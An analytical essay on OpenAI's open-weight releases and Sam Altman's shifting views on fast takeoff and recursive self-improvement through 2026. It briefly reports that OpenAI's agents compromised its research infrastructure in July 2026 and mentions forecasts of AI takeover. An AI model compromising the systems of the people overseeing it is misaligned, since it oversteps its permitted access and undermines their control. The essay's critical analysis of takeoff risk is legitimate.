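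On October 29, 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes as versions of gpt-oss for classifying content. A developer gives the model a written policy and a message, and it decides whether the message breaks the policy and explains its reasoning. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety* notes that the models are slow and expensive to run on everything a large platform receives, and that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of examples can still be more accurate. The models help honest developers rebuild some of the protection that an API provides, but they don't stop attackers, who can leave them out.

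### What OpenAI opened in 2026

OpenAI's 2026 open-weight release, Privacy Filter, was much narrower. It came out on April 22, according to devtake's *OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a 1.5B PII redactor*. The model finds and masks names, addresses, account numbers and other personal details in text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, about an eightieth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and can run locally, so sensitive text can stay on the user's machine. OpenAI uses a modified version in its own work. The model is useful, but it labels text instead of generating it and doesn't compete with any of the company's main products.

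In August 2026, OpenAI's help page on open-weight models still listed only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's release list for July through early November includes GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and several cheaper GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models, all closed. OpenAI has not released the weights of any flagship model since GPT-2.

Meanwhile, other developers overtook gpt-oss. Meta, which had drifted away from open releases, returned to them in August with a small model, Muse Glimmer. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) contrasted Meta's approach with that of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In October Meta released the much stronger Muse Spark Open. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) called it the best American open model by a wide margin. Lambert wrote that without it and another newcomer, Reflection's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open models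 would have been better than the best Western one. When Altman launched gpt-oss, he had said he was excited for the world to build on open AI made in the United States. A year later, according to Mozilla, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, were open models from China.

The safety argument has become harder to answer for OpenAI's best models. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, which is above High. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the company offered the model to selected customers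 first. It could do neither if anyone could download the weights. The case for releasing gpt-oss was that even a retrained version stayed below High, which is not true of Astra.

Some people at OpenAI also object to open weights on economic grounds. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model that rivalled the leading American ones. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) describes a long post on X in response by Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had recently hired as head of strategic futures. Ball said he might accept the risk from a model like K3, but called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and "inherently decelerationist". He argued that they "deter further AI capex", or capital spending, because companies will invest less in a technology that others give away.

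Dellinger suspected that Ball's real concern was OpenAI's revenue. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Ball was writing under his own name, so his post may not reflect company policy. But his economic argument closely resembles Altman's from 2022, since both men thought that free models make it harder to raise money for new ones. Altman had seen this as a way to hold back OpenAI's rivals, while by 2026 Ball was worried about its effect on companies like OpenAI.

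## The claim that a fast takeoff had become more plausible

A user in the January AMA asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build even better ones. Altman replied that he thought a fast takeoff was "more plausible than i thought a couple of years ago". VIVE quotes both this remark and his next sentence, "probably time to write something about this...". McKay, in *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*, also quotes the first remark and calls it a notable shift.

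Altman compared his view with an older one but gave neither a probability nor a reason. His reply would fit a rise in his estimate from 1% to 5% as well as one from 30% to 60%. VIVE guessed that OpenAI's internal research might point towards exponential improvement, but nothing in the reply supports this. Altman also did not say that OpenAI would do anything differently.

TechCrunch's report on the session warned that Altman was "notorious for overpromising". The warning applies less directly here than it would to a release date, because a fast takeoff is a danger as well as a promise. It still has some force, because the claim implies that OpenAI's technology will soon become enormously powerful, and the company was reportedly preparing one of the largest financing rounds in history.

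In a podcast interview the same month, Altman made almost the same remark and added a timescale of a few years rather than a decade. That is fast by government standards but slow compared with the scenario associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a system learns to reprogram itself and surpasses people almost at once.

### How self-improvement could speed up, and why speed matters

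Suppose a company uses its best model to write code and run experiments for the next one. The next model then arrives sooner and, because it is better at research, speeds up development of the one after it.

Whether this turns into a takeoff depends on how much each generation speeds up the next. If the first generation takes 12 months to develop and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never exceeds two years, however many generations follow. If each generation takes only 10% less time than the last, the total approaches ten years. Real development times can't shrink towards zero, since companies have to build data centres and experiments take time to run, but a modest change in the gain per generation makes a large difference.

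Work that AI cannot do also limits the gain. If agents did 80% of the research instantly and people did the rest at the old pace, research would go only five times as fast.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the runaway version an "intelligence explosion" and warns that it "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", a passage quoted in the forum post *Sam Altman apparently claims OpenAI doesn’t plan to do recursive self improvement*. Developers find many faults by testing a model and watching what goes wrong in use, which can take months. In a fast takeoff, they might still be studying one model when its successor was finished, and the faulty model might have helped to build that successor. Withdrawing the first model would then not be enough to fix the fault. Legislators are slower still, and could pass a law designed for systems several generations out of date.

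### Altman's earlier position

"A couple of years ago" points to early 2023. That February, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". He wanted a gradual transition so that people could adapt and governments could regulate.

But Altman did not predict a fast takeoff. He wrote that takeoff could be slow or fast, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably go "pretty quickly in the final stages". In 2015 he had already written on his personal blog that progress might look slow and "then all of a sudden go vertical". By the time of the AMA reply he thought a fast takeoff was more likely than he had before, but he had never ruled one out, and he gave no sign that he now wanted one.

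The revision does weaken another argument in the 2023 post. The LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes Altman as writing that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then take off slowly. He argued that if AGI came early, there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning spare computing power that developers could suddenly use to expand a new system.

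Several readers were unconvinced. One replied that an early AGI would arrive while companies could still greatly increase their computing power, so the overhang might be large. Another pointed out that Altman was raising money for chip manufacturing, which would add to the supply, and suspected that he was rationalizing what he wanted to do anyway. The objection about chips is hard to answer unless Altman expected AGI to arrive before the new factories. By January 2025 he was still predicting an early arrival, within four years, but he found a fast takeoff more plausible and was less sure that arriving early would make the takeoff slow.

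As a remedy, the 2023 post proposed that AGI developers coordinate and slow down at critical moments. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the post to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists asked once climate change became a real threat. It is easy to promise to be careful later. In the AMA, Altman thought the dangerous case had become more plausible, but he did not mention slowing down.

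Altman's position on self-improvement was also unclear. Nate Silver reported in his 2024 book *On the Edge* that Altman had called it "really scary" and said OpenAI wasn't pursuing it. A forum user who posted about this remark suspected a misunderstanding, since automating AI research seemed to be part of OpenAI's plan. A commenter suggested that Altman was rejecting only a model that improves itself continuously without human approval, not one that helps people build the next model. That would reconcile the remark with what OpenAI did later.

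### Two other questions about risk

Another user in the January session imagined that it was 2030 and OpenAI had built a system better than its own best researchers, and asked whether there was a plan beyond "offer it on the website". Altman answered, in VIVE's paraphrase, that the primary goal was to accelerate scientific discovery.

This describes the system's purpose, but not how OpenAI would test it or who would decide what it was allowed to do. It is also relevant to takeoff, because a system that outperformed OpenAI's researchers could accelerate AI research along with every other science. Altman had made this connection in 2023, when he called AI that accelerates science "a special case" and warned in the next sentence that an AGI might accelerate its own progress.

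In the other exchange, Weil, not Altman, defended the government's nuclear scientists. OpenAI had announced that week that it would supply models to the US National Laboratories, partly for nuclear defence research, and a user asked whether this would help to develop weapons. Weil argued that the scientists understood the models' limits and validated their work with experiments and data.

Weil's answer deals with accidents, such as a scientist trusting a wrong calculation. It doesn't address whether a model that worked perfectly would help to design weapons, which was closer to the user's question. Weil also assumed that experts would have enough time and understanding to check a model's output. That assumption is reasonable for the models of January 2025, but it would be less so in a fast takeoff.

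### The essays that followed

In his February 2025 essay "Three Observations", Altman discussed the economics of AI but did not address the speed of takeoff. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the social value of further intelligence rises very steeply.

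The logarithmic relationship, if anything, makes a fast takeoff less likely. Each equal step in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so a developer who needed ten times as much for one step would need a hundred times as much for two. Falling costs offset this, but on Altman's figures they would produce steady rather than runaway progress.

Altman came much closer to the promised piece in June with *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he announced that "the takeoff has started". He argued that existing AI tools would help researchers build better ones. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but conceded that it was different from a system rewriting its own code without human help. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, he wrote, progress would obviously be quite different. He also described two physical versions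 of the loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more data centres and robots build more robots.

Altman nevertheless expected the experience to be "impressive but manageable", because he thought technological progress follows "one smooth curve". That is weak reassurance, since something that grows tenfold every month also follows a smooth curve. Safety depends on how far AI advances in the time people need to test it and respond.

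The same difficulty affects OpenAI's broader approach. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company came to see AGI as the result of continuous progress and planned to learn about safety from experience with existing systems. OpenAI could hold this view and still expect a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff would leave it less time to learn from each model before the next one arrived.

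Fortune (2025) qualified Altman's concession about autonomous self-improvement, reporting that a growing number of researchers were looking for ways to make AI improve its own code. One of them was Jeff Clune, whose team had recently presented a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Altman suggested solving alignment first, so that AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. A fast takeoff could produce superintelligence before anyone had solved alignment.

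### OpenAI's figures on automated research

By 2026 Altman had moved from finding a fast takeoff more plausible to predicting one. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as saying, "It's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought". He called this "stressful and anxiety-inducing". This time he gave a reason, saying that technology OpenAI was using internally had sped up its research.

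OpenAI published evidence for this claim on September 6. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision.

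By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautioned that this did not mean 3.1 times as much research. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power. The agents did little high-level planning, and over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

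On November 18 OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents had completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

The mix of tasks changed over those months, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents did well at monitoring training runs but had a 75% failure rate on inference code, the software that serves models to users.

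Staff complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is more direct evidence of recursive self-improvement than any of the success rates, because an AI system contributed ideas to a later one.

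### Why faster research is not yet a fast takeoff

If agents doubled the speed of research only once, a decade of progress would take five years, but a takeoff requires later models to keep increasing the speed. OpenAI's success rates cover seven months and count completed tasks, so they can't show whether that is happening. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures because the work that is hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time. A takeoff also starts from roughly human-level AI, and it is doubtful that Astra has reached that level across most work.

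The evaluation organization METR measured the pace of progress more directly at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The Rundown AI notes that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Given the estimate, AI is probably already speeding up AI development, but one increase is not enough to tell whether another will follow.

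Experts drew very different conclusions from the autumn's evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected very rapid progress soon, thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that forecasts of imminent superintelligence greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. One projection from benchmark scores estimated that leading models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which works out at about 12 minutes. The models can do much longer tasks, but far less reliably. Naam added that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. His data are a serious problem for predictions of a takeoff within months, but less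 so for Altman's timescale of a few years.

### Attempts to limit the speed

OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of that drop, so the total fell little. OpenAI acknowledged that computing power would naturally shift to other uses.

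OpenAI also admitted in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that chief scientist Pachocki called at the same time for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI companies.

On November 30, Altman added his own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where he and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said on X that the limits could rise as safety measures improved. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it absurd that the head of a leading AI company would voice this concern as if someone else were responsible. The criticism is fair about OpenAI's own pace, although slowing down would not stop its competitors.

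On a podcast released on December 6, Altman said his confidence that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong was "not super-high". Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes him as wanting limits on "how fast and how far" it may go. Altman had not mentioned any such limits in his Reddit reply 22 months earlier.
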